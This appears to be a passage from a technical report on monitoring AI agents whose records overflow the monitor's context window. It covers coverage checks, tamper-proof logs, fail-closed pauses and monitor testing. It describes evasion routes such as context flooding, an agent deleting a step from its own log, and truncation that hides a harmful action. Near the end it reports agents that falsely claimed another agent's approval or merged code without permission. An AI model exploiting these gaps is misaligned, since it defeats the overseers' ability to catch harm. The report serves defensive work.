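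If the monitor reads each sampled step with the five before it for context, it processes up to six times as much text. With 10% of steps sampled, a step then reaches the monitor if the sample includes it or any of the next five, so coverage is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. But the monitor still judges only 10% of steps and reads the other 37% only as context.

### A different rate for each type

A monitor that samples all steps at the same rate uses most of its budget on file reads and searches, which usually make up much of a record. It makes more sense to set the rate by type of step and always read the consequential ones. The table shows one way to divide the 5,000-step record.

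| Type of step | Steps in the record | Rate | Steps read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting, sending, paying, changing permissions, or unknown | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| Other commands and file edits | 850 | 20% | 170 |
| Reading and searching | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |

The monitor judges 400 steps, fewer than the 500 it would judge at a uniform rate of 10%. The chance that it reads the backup deletion rises from 10% to 100%.

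The monitor needs some context for each of the 400 steps. Giving it the five preceding steps without their results adds 800 to 2,200 tokens each time, depending on how much of a step is tool output. The total is 720,000 to 1.28 million tokens, or $1.44 to $2.56, plus the user's messages and the monitor's instructions. Reading the whole record once would cost $10.

These rates also limit what someone can gain by lengthening the record. If they add 45,000 file reads, the monitor has to read 900 more steps, but it still reads the deletion. If they add thousands of deletions instead, the monitor has to read them all. The developer shouldn't cap the number of steps the monitor reads from this group, and can split the group into segments if it outgrows the window.

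The samples from the lower groups help correct the list of types. After four records like this one, the monitor would have checked 320 reading and searching steps. If it found none that were harmful, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such steps are harmful, provided the monitor reliably notices harm. If it found a harmful one, such as a search for access tokens, the developer could move that type to the top group.

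## How can a gap be noticed, and what should happen then?

An ordinary program can find a gap by comparing the steps an agent took with the steps the monitor received. Language models are much less reliable at noticing missing text, so a developer shouldn't leave this to the monitor. When the program finds a gap, it should send the missing steps to the monitor, and the agent shouldn't do anything irreversible until the monitor has read them.

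### Can the monitor notice the gap itself?

A gap is fairly obvious if software cuts the oldest 105 steps of a 300-step job, because the monitor's input starts in the middle of the work, without the user's request. If software cuts the newest 105 steps instead, the input looks like the record of a job that ended at step 195.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find missing text under easier conditions than a monitor has. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

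The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code changes. Of the three, code changes are the most like a coding agent's record, and no model scored above 40.0% on them.

Models detected inserted lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a monitor may struggle to notice the absence of a single important step. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens, which was longer than the texts themselves.

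Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on information from other positions in its input. An inserted line occupies positions that the mechanism can use, while a deleted line leaves none.

To test this idea, the researchers replaced each missing line with a marker, either the words "missing line" or a row of ten underlines. Across three models and both markers, scores rose by an average of 35.7% in relative terms. With the "missing line" marker, for example, Llama 4 Maverick's average rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where lines are missing and how many, which would help almost any reader.

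Software that cuts a record should leave a marker, such as "steps 98–202 removed", since this takes only a few tokens. But the developer has to add the marker to the code that makes the cut, and a developer who knows about the cut can also handle it properly.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The project website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists only 2025 models in its top ranks.

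### Looking for omissions without a complete copy

A monitor that receives a cut record doesn't have the original to compare it with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI software that drafts a clinical note from a consultation, and a second model, the judge, checks the note. The judge has a transcript of the consultation but no complete version of the note.

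The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a version with one error. In 298 pairs, the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy. In the other 202, it was something added or altered. They then tested eight judge designs, which differed in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how often it was asked.

The judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%.

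In practice, a judge gets one note rather than a pair. Among the designs with an acceptable false alarm rate, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on both completeness and accuracy flagged more than 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

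Splitting the task into smaller questions helped. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. One version, which used a separate request for each stage, caught 24.6% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. Another, which used a single request, caught 36.9% with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the first version caught none of the omissions and the second caught 7%.

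These figures depend on the model and its settings. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning, though some prompts did better when the researchers allowed it. A judge based on a Gemini model caught about 20% of omissions at a false alarm rate below 4%, but it was far better at finding additions and alterations. Fox's company, Composo, also uses such a judge in production, so it has an interest in a method that works.

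*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. A leading model reliably spotted answers that didn't belong. But on one set of lists, it was no more likely to report a missing answer when the list was incomplete than when it was complete, and on another set it was less likely to.

Unlike the judge in the clinical study, a monitor of an agent has no transcript from which to work out what its input should contain. But the developer can number the steps of the agent's job, without the judgement needed to list the facts in a consultation. An ordinary program can then check exactly for missing steps. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could also solve their tests, in time proportional to the length of the text.

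### Counting the steps with a program

The check has three parts:

1. The program that runs the agent's tools numbers every step as it writes the step to the full record.
2. The program that calls the monitor saves the numbers of the steps in each request.
3. A comparison removes the saved numbers from the list of all steps. Whatever remains is unread.

For example, suppose an agent takes 12 steps and the monitor reads them in three requests:

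| Request | Steps in the request | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 5 |
| B | 5–8 | 4 |
| C | 10–12 | 3 |

Step 9 is in none of the requests, so coverage is 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. A developer who only added up the number of steps sent would get 12 and conclude that nothing was missing, because step 5 was sent twice. The program has to compare the numbers themselves, which takes one line of Python:

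`unread = set(all_steps) - set(sent_steps)`

The result is also more useful than a percentage, because it identifies the step to send next.

A step can also arrive incomplete. If software shortens a test log from 30,000 tokens to 100, the step's number is still on the list. To detect this, the program can compute a hash of each step, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. If the hash of the text in the request differs from the hash in the full record, the monitor didn't get the whole step.

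The list of sent steps has to describe the text after the last cut. If the developer's program records steps 1–300 and a gateway then drops steps 1–105, the list will wrongly show full coverage. Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the provider reports would reveal this loss, as well as any truncation by the provider itself.

The developer can also put a random code in each step and ask the monitor to repeat a few of the codes. Asking for step numbers would be a weaker test, since a model could guess a missing number from its neighbours. A wrong code may only be a copying error, but a correct one is good evidence that the monitor received the text around it.

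The list of all steps can also have gaps. If the logging program crashes at step 290 and the agent continues to step 300, the last ten steps are on neither list, and comparing the lists doesn't reveal the gap. The program that runs the tools can prevent this by writing each command to the record first and running it only if the write succeeds. Subagents need numbered records too. The main agent's record should list every subagent, or a subagent's whole conversation could go missing without leaving a gap in the numbers.

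A monitor can receive every action and still miss something harmful. But when harm is spread over several steps, the saved lists show whether the monitor ever received those steps in the same request.

### An unread step isn't a clean step

A verdict of "nothing harmful" applies only to the text the monitor received. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a general rule for such cases. If the evidence doesn't mention something, the answer "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for everything the question asks about:

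S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Here S(q) is the scope of the question, S(E) is the scope that the evidence covers completely, and the symbol between them means that S(q) lies entirely within S(E). If the question is whether the agent did anything harmful in steps 1–300 and the monitor found nothing harmful in steps 106–300, the correct answer is "unknown".

Language models often break this rule even when the input indicates that it is incomplete. Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of examples, with the same question and facts in both examples of a pair. In one example, the evidence covered the whole question, like a complete index of a conference's papers, and in the other it didn't, like the top 20 results of a keyword search. With a plain prompt, three small models answered "no" instead of "unknown" for 37% to 76% of the examples with insufficient evidence.

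Stating the rule in the prompt reduced this to between 13% and 45%. Telling the models to prefer "unknown" when in doubt reduced it further but caused the opposite error. Qwen3.5-9B then answered "unknown" for 31% of the examples with complete evidence. Larger models might do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

The program that calls the monitor should therefore decide a step's status, using the monitor's verdict as only one input. The table shows how this could work.

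| What happened | Status of the steps |
|---|---|
| The monitor received the complete steps, finished its answer and raised no flag | Read, not flagged |
| The monitor flagged a step | Flagged; any steps it didn't receive are still unread |
| The provider refused the request | Unread |
| The monitor's answer stopped before the verdict | Unread |
| Software shortened a step's output | Partly read |

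The safest design starts every step as "unread" and has the program change the status only after a complete request and a finished verdict. The step then stays unread if something fails in a way the developer didn't foresee. A status reporting that detection was skipped, such as Model Armor's, should also leave the step unread.

### How audit logs deal with the same problem

When a check is incomplete, a system can stop (fail closed) or carry on (fail open). Designers of computer systems have long faced a similar choice about audit logs, which record what users and programs do. If the log is full or the logging software breaks, they must decide whether the system should keep working without a complete record.

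NIST, the US standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls. Control AU-4 requires organisations to provide enough storage for their logs. When logging fails, *AU-5*, as reproduced by CSF Tools, requires them to alert specified people within a set time and take further actions of their own choosing, such as overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system or generating no more records.

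According to Open Security Architecture, an organisation may also decide to take no action beyond the alert. The time limit for the alert is new since the previous revision. For systems that need the strongest protection, NIST also asks for a warning about storage capacity, so that someone can act before records are lost.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, specifies what its providers must do when audit logging fails. Cloudaware's *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* gives the required action as "overwrite oldest record". This keeps the service running, but it leaves the log as open to flooding as a monitor that keeps only the newest steps, so the alert is the main protection.

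Security guides for US military systems have different rules for different products when auditing fails. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* includes a rule that an application must shut down by default unless availability is an overriding concern. According to ATO Pathways, a database that loses contact with the central log server but has to keep running must store its records locally and synchronise them later.

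STIG Viewer's *Trend Micro TippingPoint IDPS Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) covers a device that blocks network attacks. It advises against shutting the device down except as a last resort, because the device performs a critical security function. The same reasoning applies to a monitor, so if a check fails, the developer should stop the agent, or some of its actions, but keep the monitor running.

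The Common Criteria (2022), a catalogue of requirements for evaluating the security of IT products, sets out the options most clearly. It is also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). In the current ISO/IEC numbering, its requirements for storing audit data (FAU_STG) cover the response to a possible loss of data in FAU_STG.4 and the prevention of that loss in FAU_STG.5.

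Version 3.1, the previous edition, gave three choices for a full log: ignore new events, prevent them or overwrite the oldest records. Preventing events means failing closed, except that an authorised user with special rights can still act, and may be needed to fix the problem. The other two options let work continue but lose records. Ignoring new events loses the latest records and overwriting loses the earliest, just as the two simplest ways of truncating a transcript lose its end or its beginning.

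Unlike an overwritten log entry, which is gone unless someone has a copy, a step that software cut from the monitor's input is still in the full record, so the monitor can read it later. Failing closed may therefore mean only a short pause.

### What a stop costs

The first response to a gap should usually be to send the monitor the steps it missed. In the 300-step job, the 105 unread steps contain 105,000 tokens, which fit in one request and cost 21 cents at $2 per million tokens. If the monitor takes a minute to read them, this delays the agent by at most a minute.

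Stopping a session is more disruptive when nobody can close the gap quickly, for example because the monitor is out of service or the developer has set a spending limit. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues gathered, more than a tenth of the records would probably be too long for a monitor with a 200,000-token window. A company that stopped every such session until a person had reviewed it would interrupt over 100 sessions in every 1,000. If one session in 1,000 contained harm, whatever its length, only about one stop in 1,000 would interrupt a harmful session.

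A false stop wastes the agent's work and someone's time, and it can also cause damage. For example, an agent that stops after moving half of a database to a new server may leave both servers unusable, so a pause should come before such an operation rather than during it.

Failing closed also gives outsiders a way to disrupt an agent's work. If a web page contains enough text to overfill the monitor's window, any agent that reads the page will stop. This is still better than letting the page's author hide a harmful action, but a company whose agents stop several times a day will be tempted to turn the check off.

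Whether to pause before a particular action depends on a simple comparison:

chance of harm × cost of the harm > cost of the pause

Suppose a pause costs $5 in staff time. Emailing a customer list to an outside address could cause a $500,000 loss, so it is worth pausing the agent first if the chance of harm is above 1 in 100,000. A spelling correction on a help page would cost only $10 to reverse, so a pause is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 50%. These figures are invented, but the two actions differ enough that a single rule for both would be a poor choice.

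### Pausing only consequential actions

A developer can let the agent continue reading, searching and making reversible edits while the monitor still has steps to read, but make it wait before deleting, sending, paying or changing permissions. In most jobs, the monitor could catch up before the agent reached such an action. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter about the actions it checks, and doesn't run them automatically if the conversation is too long for the monitor. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a whole session.

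The developer has to identify consequential actions in advance, as when choosing what the monitor reads, and the program should treat an unknown action as consequential. This could still miss some harm, for example if the agent finds an access token during the gap and uses it in a command the developer listed as harmless. The monitor also has to read the missing steps before it judges the waiting action, because the action may look harmless without them.

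### Capping the output of each step

Developers can make gaps less likely by limiting how much text one step can add. Suppose the program returns at most 2,000 tokens of any tool result to the agent and accepts commands of at most 500 tokens. Each step then adds at most 2,500 tokens, so 78 steps always fit in the example monitor's 195,000 tokens for the record. If the monitor reads the record every 78 steps, and the agent waits for each reading to finish, no step can fall outside the monitor's window.

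Without a cap on the length of each result, the developer can't guarantee that any given number of steps will fit in the monitor's window, since a few long results could fill it. The developer could instead run the monitor whenever the new text reaches a certain length, but a single result could still be longer than the window.

The cap has to apply to the text the agent receives as well as to the monitor's copy. If the agent gets a full web page while the monitor gets only the first 2,000 tokens, the agent may follow an instruction that the monitor never received. The program can save the rest of the result and let the agent open it in pieces, with each piece becoming a new numbered step.

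A cap makes the agent slower. Reading the whole 30,000-token test log would take 15 steps instead of one, and writing a long file would take several commands. The agent may also miss an error at the end of a log if it reads only the first piece, so for test results a developer could return the beginning and the end, with a marker between them. A cap also doesn't reduce the total amount of text the monitor may have to read, since an agent can still take thousands of steps.

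### Queueing steps for later review

If nobody can read the missing steps in time, the program can let the agent continue and queue those steps for later review. This works for harm that someone can repair later, such as an unwanted edit in a project with a full version history, but not for a payment or a message to a stranger.

A queue of unread segments needs a monitor with enough capacity to clear it and a deadline for reading each segment. If a company's agents add 500 segments a day and its monitor can clear 400, the queue will contain 3,000 segments after 30 days, and a new segment will wait more than a week. If the software then drops the oldest segments to make room, the monitor will never read them, just as if they had been truncated. It is better to pause the agents adding to the queue once the oldest segment has passed its deadline.

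Human reviewers will probably run out of capacity before the monitor does. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, compare the reviewers of agents' actions with computer security analysts, who receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security centres. An unread segment should therefore go to the monitor first, and to a person only if the monitor flags it or can't read it.

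Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more monitoring than one that summarises meetings. The response to a gap could also depend on the risk. The meeting agent could keep working while its unchecked actions are queued for later review, whereas the loan agent could wait until they have been checked.

### Keeping the full record out of the agent's reach

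The coverage check works only if the list of all steps is correct. Suppose an agent that can edit its own record uploads a credential at step 9 of a 12-step job. If it then deletes step 9 from the record and renumbers the rest, the monitor receives all 11 remaining steps, and coverage is 100%.

NIST's control AU-9 addresses this for ordinary logs. It requires organisations to protect both the logs and the logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. NIST also lists stronger measures:

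- storing the log on a physically separate system
- writing it to media that can't be overwritten
- giving some privileged users read-only access
- requiring two people to approve a deletion

NIST warns that a privileged user who is being audited could interfere with the logging or change the records. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that stores its log is in the same position, even if it has shown no sign of misusing those rights. It could also damage the log by accident, for example while clearing disk space.

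The program that runs the agent's tools should therefore send each step to a separate store, using an account that can add records but not change or remove them. The agent must not have access to this account or to the program's files. The list of steps the monitor received needs the same protection, because anyone who could edit it could mark step 9 as read.

Hashes can make later changes visible. The program computes each step's hash from its text, its number and the previous step's hash:

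h(n) = H(h(n−1), n, text of step n)

H is the function that produces the fingerprint. If someone changes step 9, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But someone who can rewrite the whole record can also recompute every hash, so the developer needs to keep the latest hash and step number somewhere else, or sign the hashes. In the signatures NIST describes, a secret key creates the signature and anyone can check it with a public key. The developer can also use the stored step number to detect whether someone has removed steps from the end, which the chain of hashes alone would not show.

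Summaries need a similar safeguard. NIST's control AU-7 allows organisations to condense logs for analysts, provided that this doesn't alter the original content or the order of events. For an agent, this means compaction should work on a copy.

The main objection to a complete record is its cost. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a company such as a bank, and advise companies to be selective about what they store. But a coverage check can't find a step that nobody recorded. One compromise is to keep the number, command and hash of every step permanently, and to delete bulky results from low-risk steps after the monitor has read them. The record also contains whatever the agent read, which may include passwords and customer data, so the developer has to restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

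### What EU law requires

The European Union will legally require logs for some agents. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws can require a different period.

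High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't classed as high-risk, so these rules wouldn't cover many of the agents discussed here.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

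The three articles deal with whether logs exist and how long companies keep them, but don't set a minimum for how much of a log a monitor must read. The Act separately requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and a company might find it hard to show this if its monitor had skipped a third of the record. But a company could keep complete logs for six months, as the articles on logging require, without checking which steps its monitor had received.

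## How is a monitoring system tested for this weakness, and what is known from use?

A developer can test a monitoring system by checking separately whether a step reaches the monitor, whether the monitor detects it, and whether the response comes in time, because a single overall score would not show which of these failed.

### Testing coverage

A coverage test checks whether every step in a record reaches the monitor. The developer sends an artificial record of, say, 1,200 numbered steps through the software that handles real records, but replaces the monitor with a small program that saves whatever it receives. Comparing the saved steps with the full record shows exactly which ones are missing, without using a language model. If the software cuts records by a fixed rule, it removes the same steps every time, so the developer doesn't need to repeat the test.

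The test records should include one just under the monitor's limit, one just over it and one ten times the limit. They should also include a single tool result that exceeds the limit, a compacted conversation and a subagent.

The replacement program can't reveal truncation inside the provider's service, as with OpenAI's "auto" setting. To detect that truncation, the developer has to send the records to the real model and compare token counts. The result holds only for the settings tested, so the developer should repeat the test after any change of model, library or gateway.

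Inspect Scout, the transcript-reading tool described earlier, saves much of the data this test needs. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, each result can include the scanner's input, any error and the calls to the model. The model calls are the best evidence of what the model received, because Scout can remove messages from a transcript before sending it.

If an error occurs, Scout by default reports it and continues with the other transcripts. The user can then retry the failed transcripts or mark the scan complete and ignore them. A scan marked complete this way can include transcripts that the model never judged.

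A coverage test should also check how the monitor handles a faulty answer from its model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* includes an example custom scanner that takes the first word of the model's answer and returns "no" if it can't find one. An empty answer therefore counts as "no", and so does `**Yes**`, because the code expects the answer to start with a letter or digit. The example is only meant to show how to write a scanner, but the same code in a monitor would record some failed checks, and even some correct flags, as clean. A test can catch this by having the replacement program return empty, unfinished and oddly formatted answers.

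### Testing whether the monitor notices harm

A reading test uses records in which somebody has already identified the harmful steps. In *ScopeJudge*, for example, experts labelled every tool call as inside or outside the limits the user had set. The records come from agents built on five model families, so a monitor is less likely to do well by handling only one agent's habits.

Test records should be as long as those the monitor will read in use. Zhang and colleagues report that the median record length in LongRCA Bench ranged from 51 to 257.5 steps, depending on the source of the jobs. At 1,800 tokens a step, the longer median is about 460,000 tokens. Records averaged only 13 steps in StepShield and 24 in HINTBench. A developer of a coding monitor could test at 15, 135 and 1,100 steps, which roughly match the median, the longest tenth and the longest hundredth of the sessions in *TraceLab*.

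The developer also needs harmless records of the same length. Mohammadi showed why with a judge that received only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, the reply was the same as in a faultless run, so the judge had no evidence of the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, because it flagged the faultless runs equally often. Mohammadi recommends a measure that removes this false credit:

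paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the same runs flagged without the fault

The result is zero for those four types. The same would happen if software cut the harmful step from a monitor's input. A monitor that flags 40% of all long records would seem to catch 40% of the hidden steps without receiving any of them. Mohammadi therefore also recommends reporting results separately for faults that reached the judge's input and faults that didn't.

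Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the limit mathematically. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of harmful records the monitor flags and the share of harmless ones it clears. For any monitor that reads one record at a time:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the harmful and harmless inputs differ, from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. If truncation removes the only difference, TV is 0 and no monitor can score above 50%. A test of how well a monitor reads its input is therefore of little use unless that input includes the harmful step.

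Longer records can also cause false alarms. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had Claude models score the records of an agent that made bank transfers from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. The harmful and harmless versions of a record differed only in the violation. In records of more than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors sometimes gave the harmless versions higher scores than the harmful ones. In a test with only harmful records, this general suspicion could have looked like successful detection.

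The researchers lengthened the records by inserting emails and file searches, and tested only 20 records at each combination of length and position. The models were from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 families, so newer models may do better.

Yang and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess at least 80% of the records in one category. A developer who excluded refusals would be reporting results for only the few records that remained. LongRCA Bench avoids this by counting invalid answers as errors.

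Test records can contain unintended clues to the correct answer. In an early version of Xu's test, monitors had to decide whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could have scored well by flagging large values. Xu found this with a simple statistical test after two leading language models had approved all 40 topics as fair. Several of the original findings disappeared after the correction. In a test of long records, the developer should check that the added text doesn't differ between the harmful and harmless versions.

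A monitor can miss violations even when it receives everything the agent did. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash that received the full transcript, including every tool call, and the code of the program that graded the agents. It missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also received the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The grading program found the violations by applying fixed rules to the tool calls. With only 27 cases, the judge's true miss rate could plausibly be between 25% and 65%, but the result suggests that developers should use an ordinary program for any rule that a program can check.

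In AI control red-teaming, testers have a model act as an adversary and measure how often the monitor catches it, as in *SHADE-Arena*.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a monitor catches the harmful step in all 60 test records. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result in independent trials is:

(1 − p)^60

A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 4.6% chance of catching every harmful step in 60 trials, so it would get a perfect result about once in 22 such tests. If p is the miss rate, setting the chance of no misses, (1 − p)^60, equal to 0.05 gives p = 4.9%. A perfect result therefore rules out a higher miss rate with 95% confidence, but not a rate such as 4%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

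| Independent trials | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

These limits are one-sided because only the highest plausible miss rate matters here. Some researchers give two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider. For a perfect score in 80 trials, Xu reports a lower limit of 95.5% on the true score, while the one-sided calculation gives 96.3%.

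The trials also have to be independent. If a developer makes 60 records by placing each of five harmful actions in 12 records, the monitor may treat each action the same way all 12 times. In the worst case, the developer has only five independent trials, and a perfect result is compatible with a miss rate of 45%. Sixty different harmful actions in 60 different jobs would give much stronger evidence.

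### Why a score from short records doesn't carry over

A monitor's score on short records is weak evidence of how it will do on long ones, because length affects both how much of the record the monitor sees and how well it reads what it sees. A 20-step record fits entirely in the monitor's window, so testing on it can't reveal a rule that cuts only records longer than 100 steps.

A long record can also make a monitor miss many more dangerous actions when the whole record fits in its window. According to *Classifier context rot*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as they did in the original records. At that rate, a monitor that missed 3% of dangerous actions in short records would miss between 6% and 90% in long ones.

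A developer can't apply one standard correction for the effect of record length, because it varies too much between models. Xu gave seven models two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them, then lengthened the records from 2 turns to 64. The scores of two models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, fell by up to 39 percentage points and ended barely above chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. No model matched the smooth decline in the average score, and scores on short records didn't predict which models would fail.

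These figures come from older models tested on artificial records, so they may not apply to current monitors. But the developer can easily repeat the test by putting the same harmful actions into short and long records and counting how many the monitor catches only in the short ones.

### How testers check a transcript scanner

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published a procedure for checking monitors and similar tools against human judgement. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls these tools scanners and lists the steps: define the purpose, organise the records, read some of them, refine the question, build the scanner, validate it and use the results. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives a shorter version.

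To validate the scanner, a tester runs it and samples its results, covering every category of answer and the uncertain cases. People then label the sampled records. Dubois and colleagues recommend that they do this without knowing the scanner's answers or what the researcher hopes to find. If the scanner reports only the records it flags, testers should also sample unflagged records to find any it missed. They should validate the scanner again if they change its model.

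The researchers' example is a scanner that detects whether an agent refused a task. On 400 samples, it achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and 99.0% accuracy for classifying their type. The text names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved them. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so a monitor that looks for a single harmful upload would probably score lower.

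Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis. That is reasonable when checking whether an evaluation worked, but a monitor's developer should keep such runs in the test because an agent can do harm before it crashes. The researchers list two important open questions: how large a validation set needs to be, and how much a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

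Inspect Scout supports this kind of validation. The user creates a file that gives the correct answer for each transcript, and Scout compares the scanner's results with it. According to Meridian Labs, Scout lets people add labels while looking at the scanner's results. This is convenient, but it conflicts with the advice to keep raters unaware of those results.

Scout reports balanced accuracy as its main figure. A score of 80% can mean that the monitor missed 40% of harmful records without any false alarms, or that it missed none but flagged 40% of harmless ones. The tester should therefore report both error rates.

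Scout also reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, but this depends on how common harmful records are in the test. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful records and 1% of harmless ones. If half the test records are harmful, its precision is 99%. If only one record in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the same monitor's precision is about 8%.

Long records are also hard for people to label. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns long transcripts into reports with links to the original passages, so a reviewer can check a claim without reading the whole transcript. But if the reviewer relies only on the report, the label may not account for what the tool left out.

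### Testing the response

A response test measures the delay between a harmful step and the pause that should follow it. The developer can plant a harmless step that the monitor has instructions to flag, such as an upload of an empty file to a test server. The program then records when the step ran, when the monitor flagged it and when the agent stopped. The number of steps the agent took before it stopped matters as much as the elapsed time.

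The delay is at least as long as the model takes to run. In *MCAIR* (2026), judges based on language models took about one to three seconds per call on average, even though full records were only about 5,000 tokens long. Felicia and colleagues measured about half a second for a judge that received only the current step. Monitors that read very long records will probably be slower.

*MCAIR* also tests a much faster method, a small classifier that calculates a risk score from the agent's internal states in less than 0.2 milliseconds. It works only if the developer has access to those states, and companies that use a model through an API usually lack that access.

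A monitor's slowest responses matter more than its average response time. If it usually responds in two seconds but takes ten minutes when its queue is full, a test under light load would miss the delay. The developer should also check that a pause stops subagents and commands that are already running, and that the agent stops as intended if the monitor crashes. When people have to notice a problem themselves, the delay can be much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anybody caught it.

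### OpenAI's replay of past incidents

OpenAI's July 2026 account of a long-running model describes a test based on real failures. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured, and the company paused access. Some of these actions looked harmful only when viewed as part of a sequence, so OpenAI added the whole-sequence monitor described earlier, which can pause a session.

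The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained the new model to retain them.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. According to OpenAI, all the actions they missed were low severity.

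The result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, or give a miss rate or false alarm rate. If there were 20 independent cases and no serious misses, for example, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%. The replays also weren't exact, because the model behaves partly at random and OpenAI couldn't recreate every situation perfectly. The model may have done something easier or harder to detect the second time. In one missed case, the command timed out before it took effect, so luck may have helped keep the damage small.

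A developer could separate these effects by first giving the monitor the original stored records, which are the same every time, and then rerunning the agent to test whether a pause works. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't say how large the monitor's window is or what happens when a sequence exceeds it. The replay is therefore evidence that reviewing whole sequences helps, but not that the monitor received every step of the longest ones.

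OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so some flags were evidently false alarms.

### What is documented from real use

The clearest documented case of lost input is the Codex bug described earlier, which replaced the reviewer's whole transcript with a short note. It shows that a reviewing model in a widely used product can lose its input, but not that a harmful action got through as a result.

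Other evidence from real use concerns monitors that missed problems for different reasons. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge for an agent that takes food and drink orders in South-East Asia. People reviewed every transcript in the sample, and the judge had caught less than a quarter of the recurring problems they confirmed. It did worse the more a problem depended on several turns of the conversation. One reason was that its instructions had no category for most of the problems, which a longer window wouldn't have fixed.

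In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real coding sessions, the AI research lab Transluce found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions. In the examples it describes, agents falsely claimed to have another agent's approval or merged code without permission, neither of which is context flooding.

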